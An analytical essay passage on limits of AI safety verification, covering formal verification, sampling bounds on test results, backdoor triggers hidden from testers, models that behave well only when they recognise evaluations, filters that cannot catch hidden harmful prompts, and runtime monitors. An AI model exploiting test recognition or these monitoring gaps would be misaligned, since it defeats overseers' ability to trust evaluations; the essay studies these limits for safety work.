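Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, even though each ReLU can either pass its number on or return zero, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. They tested 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and showed, for example, that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method starts with a standard technique for linear constraints and considers the two cases of a ReLU separately only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to another type of network, also notes that many problems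 don't require this splitting.

The team could verify these networks despite NP-completeness partly because the networks were small. It also helped that the team could write the rule as limits on distances, speeds and outputs, which nobody can do for a rule like "this answer is honest".

Language models use a different design, the transformer. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines the problem of deciding whether some input, of any length, makes a given transformer encoder (a transformer that classifies text) output yes. With fixed-precision arithmetic, the problem is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can solve every case. But it is also NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time bounded by a fixed power of the encoder's size.

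### Checking that the rules fit together

Some developers give their models a constitution, a written list of principles to follow, and a grader may have to apply the same list. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asked how hard it is to check whether such principles can be read consistently. Formally, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out some combinations. "Semantic self-verification" means deciding whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint.

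Young's example has three terms. "Helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean stating no falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data with outsiders or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

- If "helpful" means giving users what they request, "privacy" can't mean not recording, because good responses need the conversation history.
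- If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving best interests, because a correction may go against what the user asked for.

Three terms with two meanings each give eight readings:

| Helpful | Honest | Privacy | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | No falsehoods | No sharing | Yes |
| Requests | No falsehoods | No recording | No, breaks the first constraint |
| Requests | Corrects | No sharing | No, breaks the second constraint |
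| Requests | Corrects | No recording | No, breaks both |
| Best interests | No falsehoods | No sharing | Yes |
| Best interests | No falsehoods | No recording | Yes |
| Best interests | Corrects | No sharing | Yes |
| Best interests | Corrects | No recording | Yes |

Five readings satisfy every constraint, so this constitution passes. A constitution with n terms has 2ⁿ readings. Young proved that the general problem is NP-complete by turning each variable of a 3-SAT puzzle into a term and each condition into a constraint.

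This has less bearing on real graders than it may seem to, partly because the example is an easy case. Each of its constraints links only two terms, and computer scientists have long had a fast method for such problems, however many terms they contain. The difficulty begins with constraints that link three or more. Young recommends keeping constitutions computationally easy by writing principles that overlap as little as possible and constraints of the form "if this holds, then that follows", which a computer can work through one at a time.

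Young also proposes a rule of thumb that if a system quickly answers a question involving complex principles, it can't have done a complete verification. That doesn't follow from a worst-case result. A constitution with 30 ambiguous terms has about a billion readings, which an ordinary computer can check in minutes. The developer also needs to do this only once for each version of the constitution, and can store the result before anyone uses the system.

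Young expects the objection that typical cases may be easy, and answers that attackers look for the worst case. This is a good answer for prompts, which attackers choose. But the puzzle is hard because of the constitution and its constraints, which the developer writes. An attacker could make the puzzle harder only if the system treated users' instructions as additional principles.

A more immediate problem for graders is that five readings fit the constitution, and they disagree about all three terms. Suppose a chatbot records a conversation and shares it with nobody. A grader that reads "privacy" as "no sharing" passes the transcript, while one that reads it as "no recording" flags it. Young defines a second problem, whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is harder than the first. With only three terms, though, the developer can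 answer it by looking at the table and can fix the ambiguity by writing down which meaning applies.

### All finite machines and one finite machine

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that being finite does not make a model verifiable. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and how they relate to one another. The theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the statements in this language that hold in every finite structure.

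The proof relies on the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a statement that describes a complete record of M's run, giving the contents of every memory cell at every step and ending in a halt. If M halts, this record is finite, so a finite structure fits the description, but none does if M runs forever. Confirming that no finite structure fits therefore means confirming that M never halts, and no procedure can do that for every M that runs forever.

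Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety rule across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is right, but it depends on there being infinitely many such configurations, because there is no largest one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search decides the question for any single fixed structure. It would also do so for all structures up to a given size, since there are only finitely many different ones. The theorem therefore doesn't stop a developer from certifying one model with frozen weights on known hardware. It matters for a system that can keep rewriting and enlarging itself without limit, which is the kind of system the paper is about.

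For a single finite structure, Gumbau Mezquita argues instead from the amount of computation required, and concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all such cases. This is a finite counterpart to limits that Agarwal (2026) found for open-ended inputs. Gumbau Mezquita's example is chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. A computer could in principle work backwards from the final positions and find the right move everywhere, but no computer could get through them all. Chess is a good example, but it also shows how much is possible without an exact solution, since chess programs that haven't solved the game beat every human player.

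### Whether reading the weights helps

Suppose a network takes 200-bit inputs and misbehaves on exactly one of them. A grader that can only query the network may have to try all 2²⁰⁰ inputs to find the bad one. A grader that can also read the network may find it at once, for instance if the network compares its input with a stored password.

*A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) discusses the general version of this comparison for circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates. A grader that can see the circuit has to solve circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1. According to the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that most researchers in the field believe, solving every case with n input bits takes at least 2^(αn) steps for some constant α above zero. Reading the circuit might reduce the worst-case number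 of steps from 2ⁿ to, say, 2^(n/2), but that number would still grow exponentially.

A conjecture from cryptography would, if true, make reading a program's code even less useful. It comes from work on obfuscation, which tries to scramble a program's code so that it still works but reveals nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first published in 2001 by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, considers what Rice's theorem would look like for finite circuits and fast algorithms. A simple translation fails because a computer can decide some non-trivial properties of a circuit's behaviour quickly. For example, it can check whether a circuit outputs 0 when every input bit is 0 by running the circuit once.

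But that check uses the code only to run it. This led Barak and colleagues to a "scaled-down Rice's theorem": if a fast randomised algorithm can decide a property of behaviour by reading circuits, another can decide it by querying them. If this were true, access to a model's weights would never make an infeasible question about its behaviour feasible, at least for questions that have an answer for every circuit.

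Barak and colleagues could not settle this conjecture, but they did refute a broader version in which the algorithm only has to be right about circuits of a certain kind. The refutation assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Barak and colleagues used this assumption to construct a family of programs. Anyone who has efficient code that computes the same function as a program in the family can quickly recover the original program, but someone who can only query the program can't predict even one particular bit of it noticeably better than by guessing. Both versions of the conjecture are also false if fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, though few researchers expect that.

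The broader version is the relevant one for people who test models, because they only need to be right about the kinds of model that companies build. Its failure shows that reading code can reveal facts about behaviour that no feasible amount of querying would. However, the programs that prove this are "somewhat contrived", in the paper's words. They are built so that someone reading the code can recover their secrets, which is not guaranteed for the weights of a language model.

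### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies use a filter to reject dangerous prompts before they reach a language model. The filter is usually a much smaller model, since it has to be cheap and quick. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model it protects and has no access to that model's weights, that innocent prompts are highly varied, and that cryptographers can make puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve.

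The theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist, and its proof constructs a malicious one. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a talk by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress that the theorem doesn't show that any model now in use has the weakness. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though Marinov and Fitzgerald add that such a filter might itself be open to attack, and that making it trustworthy is as hard as the original problem.

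Ball and colleagues reply that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work with any model, so one bad model defeats the guarantee. That is correct for a filter meant to protect every model, but it doesn't apply to a developer who claims only that a filter works on a model it trained itself. The team also concludes that auditors should have access to a model's weights. Access would remove one of the theorem's conditions, but it wouldn't ensure that an auditor finds a hidden weakness, because searching a network for a bad input can be infeasible. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the same team argues more broadly that safety has to be part of the model and can't come from an outside filter alone.

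A grader that reads finished transcripts has an advantage over a filter on prompts because it can see what the model did and spend longer on a transcript than the model took to produce it. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem, for filters on outputs, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise, because the measure of harm may take far more computation than either the model or the filter can perform. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem doesn't apply if a grader can easily tell whether an answer is harmful, as when it checks for a leaked password.

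## What a finite number of tests can and cannot establish

Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so developers test it on a sample. Graders mislabel some outputs, and correcting for that takes human labels. But suppose for now that the grader labels every output correctly, so the only uncertainty comes from sampling.

### No failures in n tests

Let p be the share of sessions in which the model fails. If each test is an independent random draw from those sessions, one test is clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still gives a clean record a 5% chance, solve

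(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
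| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 10,000 clean transcripts from the first section therefore leave open a failure rate of up to 0.03%, which would mean 300 failures a day for a service with a million daily sessions. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise that limit to about 0.047%. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks produced no flags at the highest severity. If the monitor were perfect and the tasks independent, the rate of such conduct on those tasks would be below about one in 18,000.

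The limit shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so no number of clean tests establishes the universal claim. How strongly they support it depends heavily on what one assumed beforehand. Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, as Pierre-Simon Laplace did for a similar problem in the eighteenth century. After n clean tests, the probability that the next N sessions are all clean is then (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). For 10,000 tests and a million further sessions, that is about 1%. Suppose someone else starts with a 50% chance that the rate is exactly zero and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. After the same 10,000 tests, this person is 99.99% sure that the rate is zero. The rule of three needs no prior assumption about the failure rate, but for that reason it doesn't give a probability that the model is safe.

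### Independence and an unchanged distribution

The rule depends on the number of independent tests, which may be far smaller than the number of transcripts. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each 100 times, producing 10,000 transcripts. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the 99 repeats of each scenario add no information, and the limit is 3/100, or 3%, instead of 0.03%. In practice, the model's random choice of words also matters, so the right figure is between the two. *Position* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for research on misaligned models, recommends that researchers report how many independent trials they ran and vary the subjects, wording and format of their prompts.

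Tests can also lose their independence when a developer reuses them. Suppose a model fails 12 of 10,000 tests, the developer trains it to fix those failures, and it then passes all 10,000 of the same tests. The second run shows that the training worked on those prompts. It doesn't support the 3/n limit for other prompts, because the developer changed the model in response to its failures on the tested ones.

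The rule also assumes that the tests have the same mix of inputs as deployment. If 1% of real sessions are of a kind the tests never included, the model might fail in all of them, so the limit on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. More tests of the old kind could reduce only the 0.03%.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how large the error can get when the mix of inputs in testing differs from the mix in deployment. For example, a self-driving car's test drives may include almost no snow, while its buyer lives where it snows all winter. In the general case, some inputs trigger unsafe behaviour, and on all others the model acts exactly like a safe one. A test input is a trigger with probability at most ε, and a deployment input is a trigger with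 probability at least δ, where δ > ε. Srivastava measures harm as a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs.

The tester runs m random test inputs and then estimates the average loss in deployment. For at least one of two models, one safe and one with the trigger, the expected error of the estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The proof compares the two models:

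1. All m tests miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, both models give the same answers.
2. The deployment losses of the two models differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is at least δL/2 away from one of them.
3. If a coin toss decides which model the tester gets, the estimate is that far off at least half the time when the tests reveal nothing. Half of δL/2 is δL/4.

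Suppose ε = 0.00001, so one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, and m = 10,000, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. The true loss is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the other. The tests all miss the trigger with probability 0.905, so the error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This bound is loose, since even the best possible rule for estimating loss from test results has an expected error of about 0.24 for one of the two models.

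The rule of three still holds in this example. It puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for test inputs, and the actual rate on them is 0.001%. But the model fails in half of its deployed sessions, where the mix of inputs is different and the bound doesn't apply.

On average, the tester would need 100,000 random tests to hit the trigger once. A 95% chance of hitting it requires ln(20)/ε tests, or about 300,000, which is the rule of three solved for n. With that many tests, the lower bound on the error falls to about 0.006. However, the tester doesn't know ε in advance, and 300,000 clean tests are also consistent with a trigger that appears once in ten million test inputs.

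These worst-case results show how wrong a tester could be without having any way to notice. Srivastava cautions that they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

### Testers who choose their own inputs

Nobody has to wait for snow to turn up in a random sample. A tester who thinks of snow can go and test the car there. Srivastava therefore proves a separate bound for adaptive testers, who may choose any input and base each choice on the answers so far:

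(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, roughly 50,000 times smaller than the bound for random tests. It is so small because the proof hides the triggers by scattering them at random over all possible inputs. Every query then has the same chance ε of hitting one, so choosing queries cleverly doesn't help. But a deployment input also has an average chance of only ε of hitting a trigger. The unsafe model therefore rarely does harm, and a tester who mistakes it for the safe one is only slightly wrong about its risk.

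The wide gap returns if whoever sends the deployment inputs knows the triggers. Srivastava proves this with trapdoor functions, which are one-way functions that are easy to reverse with a secret key. If the tester can only query the model, a long random password like the one in the previous section's example would be enough, because the people who know it can trigger the harm every time.

Adaptive testing helps to the extent that triggers are things a tester might think of, such as snow or abusive language, rather than a random password.

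### Looking inside the model

A tester with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that reads them and reports whether the trigger is active. Srivastava measures its quality by γ, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. A probe whose reports carry no information has γ = 0, and a perfect one has γ = 1. According to the theorem, a tester can estimate the deployment loss to within e, with probability at least 1 − η, from

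(18/γ²e²) · ln(12/η)

deployment samples and the same number of test samples. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 62,000 of each. The trigger's rarity in tests, ε, doesn't appear in the formula.

But the theorem assumes that the tester has samples from deployment, which testers usually lack before release. The tester must also know how often the probe errs on triggered and untriggered inputs, and the error rate on triggered inputs is hard to measure when nobody has found the trigger.

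The formula that corrects for the probe's errors also contains a mistake. Suppose triggers appear in 10% of deployment sessions, harm occurs in those sessions and no others, and the probe is 90% accurate on both triggered and untriggered inputs. If harm counts as a loss of 1, the true average loss is 0.10. Srivastava's correction puts the loss on triggered inputs at 0.56 instead of 1, and the overall loss at 0.012, however many samples the tester collects. The proof weights the average loss in each of the probe's two groups by that group's share of the sample, but the estimator omits those weights. Including them removes the bias.

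A tester with a perfect grader and a random sample of deployment sessions doesn't need a probe for this purpose, because averaging the loss over about 740 sessions gives the same accuracy. A probe is more useful where nobody can grade the outputs, but its readings then need support from other evidence. *Position* warns against treating a probe's accuracy as causal evidence, since a probe can pick up a signal that accompanies the behaviour without causing it.

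### A trilemma for verifiers

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A tractable verifier finishes in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Agarwal's example is a classifier with a single parameter θ, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means that θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, though their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

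A verifier can have any two of the properties:

| Kept | Given up | On the example | On neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, complete | Tractable | Query every fraction between 0 and 1 | Exact solvers such as Reluplex |
| Sound, tractable | Complete | Certify only a limited range of inputs | Bound propagation, which computes limits on the output |
| Complete, tractable | Sound | Approve every classifier | A threshold on a score that stands in for alignment |

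As Agarwal also notes, the kind of score in the last entry is complete only by its own standard, because using it may mean rejecting an aligned model that scores badly.

The computational part of the argument combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues. The statistical part starts from the fact that a tractable verifier can query only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of queries, some aligned system and some misaligned one give identical answers, so the verifier must reach the same verdict on both. A sound verifier must reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore incomplete.

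This proof assumes that the verifier receives only answers to queries, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input. A verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05, approving 0.04 and refusing 0.06, for example. This single step gives the correct result for every classifier in the class, so the verifier is sound, complete and tractable.

Even a verifier limited to queries does well here if it queries the classifier at x = 0.05, where the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. If it approves on a 1 and refuses on a 0, it never approves a misaligned classifier, and the only aligned one it refuses has θ equal to exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a sound verifier with n queries must wrongly refuse a range of aligned classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, which is 5% of the whole range for nine queries. But that proof sets the boundary between aligned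 and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its queries, and a tester who knows where the boundary is would query there.

The trilemma holds despite these objections because the computational half of the argument is enough to establish it. If sound and complete verifiers can't be tractable, no verifier has all three properties. The objections do refute Agarwal's further claim that the statistical barrier would remain even if computers could solve NP-complete problems quickly. In that case, a verifier that reads the weights could settle the questions that Katz and colleagues studied, however few inputs it queried.

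Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A sound method, which works out the range of values each layer can produce, certified up to 49% of the region but returned "inconclusive" for 64% and more. It failed because its estimates of each layer's range became too loose over larger regions. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the gap that the statistical proof predicts, but the failure has a different cause, since the method uses the network's weights and makes no queries. The network also matched its targets on only 95% of a grid of points, so it may not have satisfied the rule everywhere.

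The statistical argument still describes the practical situation with language models better than the example suggests. No one can tell whether a language model is honest by inspecting its billions of weights, the way one can read θ from the classifier, and a grader that sees only transcripts has only the model's answers as evidence.

### A rule with an expiry date

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, Scientific American, January 2025) uses this limitation to argue that safety testing can never work. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well, so Arvan concludes that no research could show which one the model has learned until it is too late. The date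 has since passed, but Arvan could make the same argument with a later one.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle about emeralds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains his word "grue", which means green before a certain time t, or blue after it. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, but it is hard to say why. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a speaker who starts with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to define "green" by a date.

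Arvan's argument therefore applies to everything that people learn from experience. The same inspections fit both "this bridge holds lorries" and "this bridge holds lorries until next March", and the same is true of tests on medicines and brakes. If evidence is worthless whenever it also fits a rule that expires, nobody has evidence about the future. This problem also affects Arvan's own remedy, which is to secure good behaviour from AI as societies do from people, through police, military and social practices. The case for deterrence rests on past experience, which also fits "deterrence works until 2030".

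A related argument is that misalignment must be more likely than alignment because, for any set of test results, far more misaligned rules than aligned ones fit. The argument fails because ordinary training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay about a similar argument that AI systems will scheme against their developers, gives the example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the others wrong. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise. Networks can also represent the bad solutions, since other researchers deliberately produced some that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

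This reply rests on experience with many trained networks, which is the kind of evidence the dated rule was meant to undermine. Induction cannot be justified without some such assumption. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) discusses a more modest defence by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz considers a forecaster who tracks how often each available prediction method errs and learns from those errors. With some ways of doing this, the forecaster's average error per round approaches that of the best method over many rounds. But this guarantee applies to the long run and to a forecaster who sees every mistake, so it offers little assurance about a first mistake that is hidden or catastrophic.

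### When the model may recognise a test

Unlike an emerald's colour, a language model's conduct can depend on signs that it is being tested, or on anything else in its input, and developers have seen models remark on such signs. "Behaves well when it looks like a test" is therefore a more serious rival hypothesis than a rule with an arbitrary date. Training could produce this behaviour if the graded sessions shared a feature that real ones lack.

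Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One imagined agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path only where it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass all 1,000 tests. The rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for layouts with guardrails. Testing more layouts of the same kind would lower that bound but never distinguish the two agents.

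The paper's main theorem states that a test can't distinguish two models that behave alike throughout the test and differently outside it. This nearly restates its assumption, so the important question is whether training can produce such models. Using only ordinary supervised training, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but doesn't show that it is common in models whose developers didn't aim for it.

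To argue from tests to deployment, a tester therefore needs evidence that the model can't tell them apart, or that it behaves the same when it can. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound that helps with the former. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives any kind of action in tests and in deployment. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the mutual information between what the model sees and whether it is in a test, assuming the two are equally likely. If its inputs carry no information about this, I is zero and the model must behave the same in both.

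If the best possible guesser, given everything the model sees, could tell tests from real sessions with accuracy a, then V is at most 2a − 1. At 51% accuracy, the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in tests by up to 2 percentage points. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is then about 2.03% instead of 0.03%, so even slightly recognisable tests can matter far more than sample size. To keep the limit below 0.1%, the best guesser could be right at most 50.035% of the time. A tester can train a classifier to look for differences, but a better classifier might find some that the first one missed.

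Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real sessions. They can also change suspected cues one at a time, for example by removing the guardrails from half the layouts, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This second method works only for cues someone has thought of.

A developer that grades real sessions, picked at random after they end, doesn't need to disguise a test. The model can't adapt its behavior to a choice that nobody has made yet, so the rule of three applies to the deployed sessions from which the developer draws the sample. But any harm in those sessions has already happened by the time the developer grades them. The sample also can't cover situations that haven't yet arisen. Arvan has a point here even without dated rules, because no language model has had real power over humanity, so no one has observed how one would behave with it.

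For those situations, the tester needs evidence about why the model behaves well. One way is to find the internal signal that tracks whether a session looks like a test, suppress it, and see whether the model still follows the rule. This gives stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it tests whether the behaviour depends on the signal. But the model may have other ways of recognising a test, and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a habit tied to the test.

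## What can still be proved, and how often bounded checks fail in simulation

No finite set of tests can show that a model never does harm, and no procedure can decide the question for every model. A gatekeeper that chooses which programs may run can still guarantee that it never admits a harmful one, because it is allowed to reject harmless programs too. The guarantee is useful if the gatekeeper rejects few programs that people need.

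Pérez-Acle makes this precise with three classes of program. P contains the permitted programs, which never break the rule. O contains the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, all of them permitted. A contains the programs that it does admit. With ⊆ meaning "lies inside", the gatekeeper does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Any class A that satisfies this is a *separator*. It may leave out permitted programs, as long as they are not in O.

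By the separator theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this job exactly when some decidable class lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep a program waiting forever, a confirmable class is enough. To prove this, note that running a gatekeeper shows which programs it admits, so the class A of those programs is decidable, or confirmable if the gatekeeper sometimes waits forever. Conversely, anyone who can check membership in a class between O and P can admit exactly the programs in that class.

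Whether the impossibility results apply therefore depends on how much O contains. If the gatekeeper must admit every permitted program, A has to equal P, and the results apply again. But a company that only needs scripts to add up spreadsheet columns could have its gatekeeper admit only scripts made entirely of instructions for reading, adding and printing numbers. Pérez-Acle's own example is smaller still, containing only programs with two instructions, which load a number and return it. These programs never open the safe, publish nothing and always answer, so reading the code is enough to confirm that they follow all three of Pérez-Acle's rules.

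Making some permitted programs optional does not always help. Suppose users label each request "mandatory" or "optional", and any permitted program may come with either label. The gatekeeper may ignore optional requests, but it must still recognise every permitted program when it is labelled "mandatory", which is as hard as before.

Users also notice that a separator admits one version of some program and refuses another version that does exactly the same thing. In a general-purpose language, any checker that always decides, and admits some programs but not others, must do this because, by Rice's theorem, a decidable class of programs can't depend on behaviour alone unless it contains all programs or none.

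### The Linux kernel's gatekeeper

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bad memory access there can compromise the whole machine, so the kernel's verifier must first prove that the program stays within its memory and stops on every input. The verifier follows every path through the program and records the range each value could fall in.

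*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that this method rejects. The program has 800 bytes of space. It writes a first record of u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then a second record of at most 800 − u bytes directly after it. The second record ends at byte u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest. But the verifier has stored only that the second record starts between bytes 0 and 800 and is 0 to 800 bytes long. It adds the two ranges, gets a possible end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

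Such refusals create extra work for programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to get their programs accepted by the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. In 27 of these cases, the developers had to restructure a large program because it exceeded the verifier's internal limits. Developers split one caching system into seven programs.

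The verdict can also depend on the compiler, the tool that translates source code into instructions. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of two short functions that the verifier rejects if the compiler's optimisation is off. Many eBPF programs pass only with optimisation on, even though it isn't supposed to change what a correct program does.

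The verifier's approval covers only the properties it checks. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through. One leaks leftover memory contents, which an attacker can use to work out where the kernel's code is stored.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Proof-carrying code removes some of the needless refusals. When the eBPF verifier can't establish that a check holds, an extension called the eBPF Certificate Framework writes down the formula

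P ∧ ¬C

which means that the program takes this path (P) and the check fails (not C). A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that the formula contradicts itself, and the kernel only has to check the proof. For the 800-byte program, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. This framework and a similar project have made the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject.

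The gatekeeper admits only programs that come with a valid proof. In the separator theorem's terms, this class is confirmable, and it always leaves out some safe programs, such as the one that searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one.

The guarantee depends on the proof checker being correct. The framework's checker was about 5,000 lines of code, and Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in it when they tried to describe it formally. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises but accepted whatever conclusion the proof supplied. The team showed that an attacker could forge proofs to get unsafe programs into the kernel. People can miss errors even in a checker short enough to read line by line.

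Keel, the team's replacement, has a machine-checked proof of its own. It accepts a certificate only if the formula is contradictory, and it finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. In a test on 1,891 certificates, it accepted all the ones the old checker accepted and 16 valid ones the old checker had refused. It also rejected the forgeries. Users must still trust the parts the proof doesn't cover, including the C compiler and the verifier that writes the formulas.

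This arrangement suits programs written by AI. A language model could write both an eBPF program and its proof, and nobody would need to trust the model, because the checker treats all proofs alike. But the guarantee covers only the program's memory use and running time, so the model could still lie to the user about what the program is for.

### Budgets and monitors

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, limits the computation in each transaction with a budget called gas. This limit guarantees that every transaction stops and makes questions about the transaction decidable. However, the budget theorem implies that an advance check that is always right can take about as much computation as running the transaction.

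A runtime monitor lets a program run and blocks any forbidden operation it attempts, so nobody has to judge the program beforehand. Developers can put budgets and monitors around any of today's agents, whatever their weights. The guarantee is strong for a rule like "never deletes a file" if every deletion must pass through the monitor. It is much weaker for "never misleads the user", because misleading sentences don't involve a particular operation that the monitor could block. If a developer uses a model grader to detect such sentences, the developer can guarantee only an error rate, which somebody has to measure.

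### Neural networks on a limited range of inputs

Tools such as Reluplex try to prove that no input in a bounded region makes a trained network's output break a stated limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest between such tools. In the 2025 contest, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

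Many of the fast tools work out a range for each value in the network, much as the eBPF verifier does, and can fail in the same way. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

The output is a + b, which is always 1. Suppose the rule is that the output must not exceed 1.5. The tool adds the ranges of a and b, which each run from 0 to 1, and gets an upper limit of 2, so it can't certify the network. If it splits the region at x = 0.5, then in each half one of the two values is at most 0.5, so the upper limit drops to 1.5 and the proof succeeds. With 100 inputs, however, splitting every range in half creates 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

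As Agarwal points out, fast tools of this kind are sound but incomplete. Their guarantee covers the actual trained weights and every input in the region, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do. In principle, these tools also apply to language models, which are trained networks too, but only for rules that can be written as limits on numbers, which excludes honesty.

### Building models that always stop

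In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting from a finite set of models and operations that provably have some property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every model built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such models.

The paper's worked example is halting. Each addition, multiplication and activation function in a neural network takes a fixed time, so a network with a finite number of layers always halts. Halting carries over from the parts to the whole, but honesty may not. One component can list five true facts, and another can pick two of them that mislead the reader. The paper doesn't identify any operations that preserve honesty.

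For models that always stop, the paper proposes a filter instead. A judge function checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a standard output the judge is known to approve. Every final output then satisfies the judge, however the model was trained. A developer could put such a filter around a language model today. But with a model grader as the judge, the proof shows only that every output passes the grader, so if the grader misses a fifth of harmful answers, the filter lets those through.

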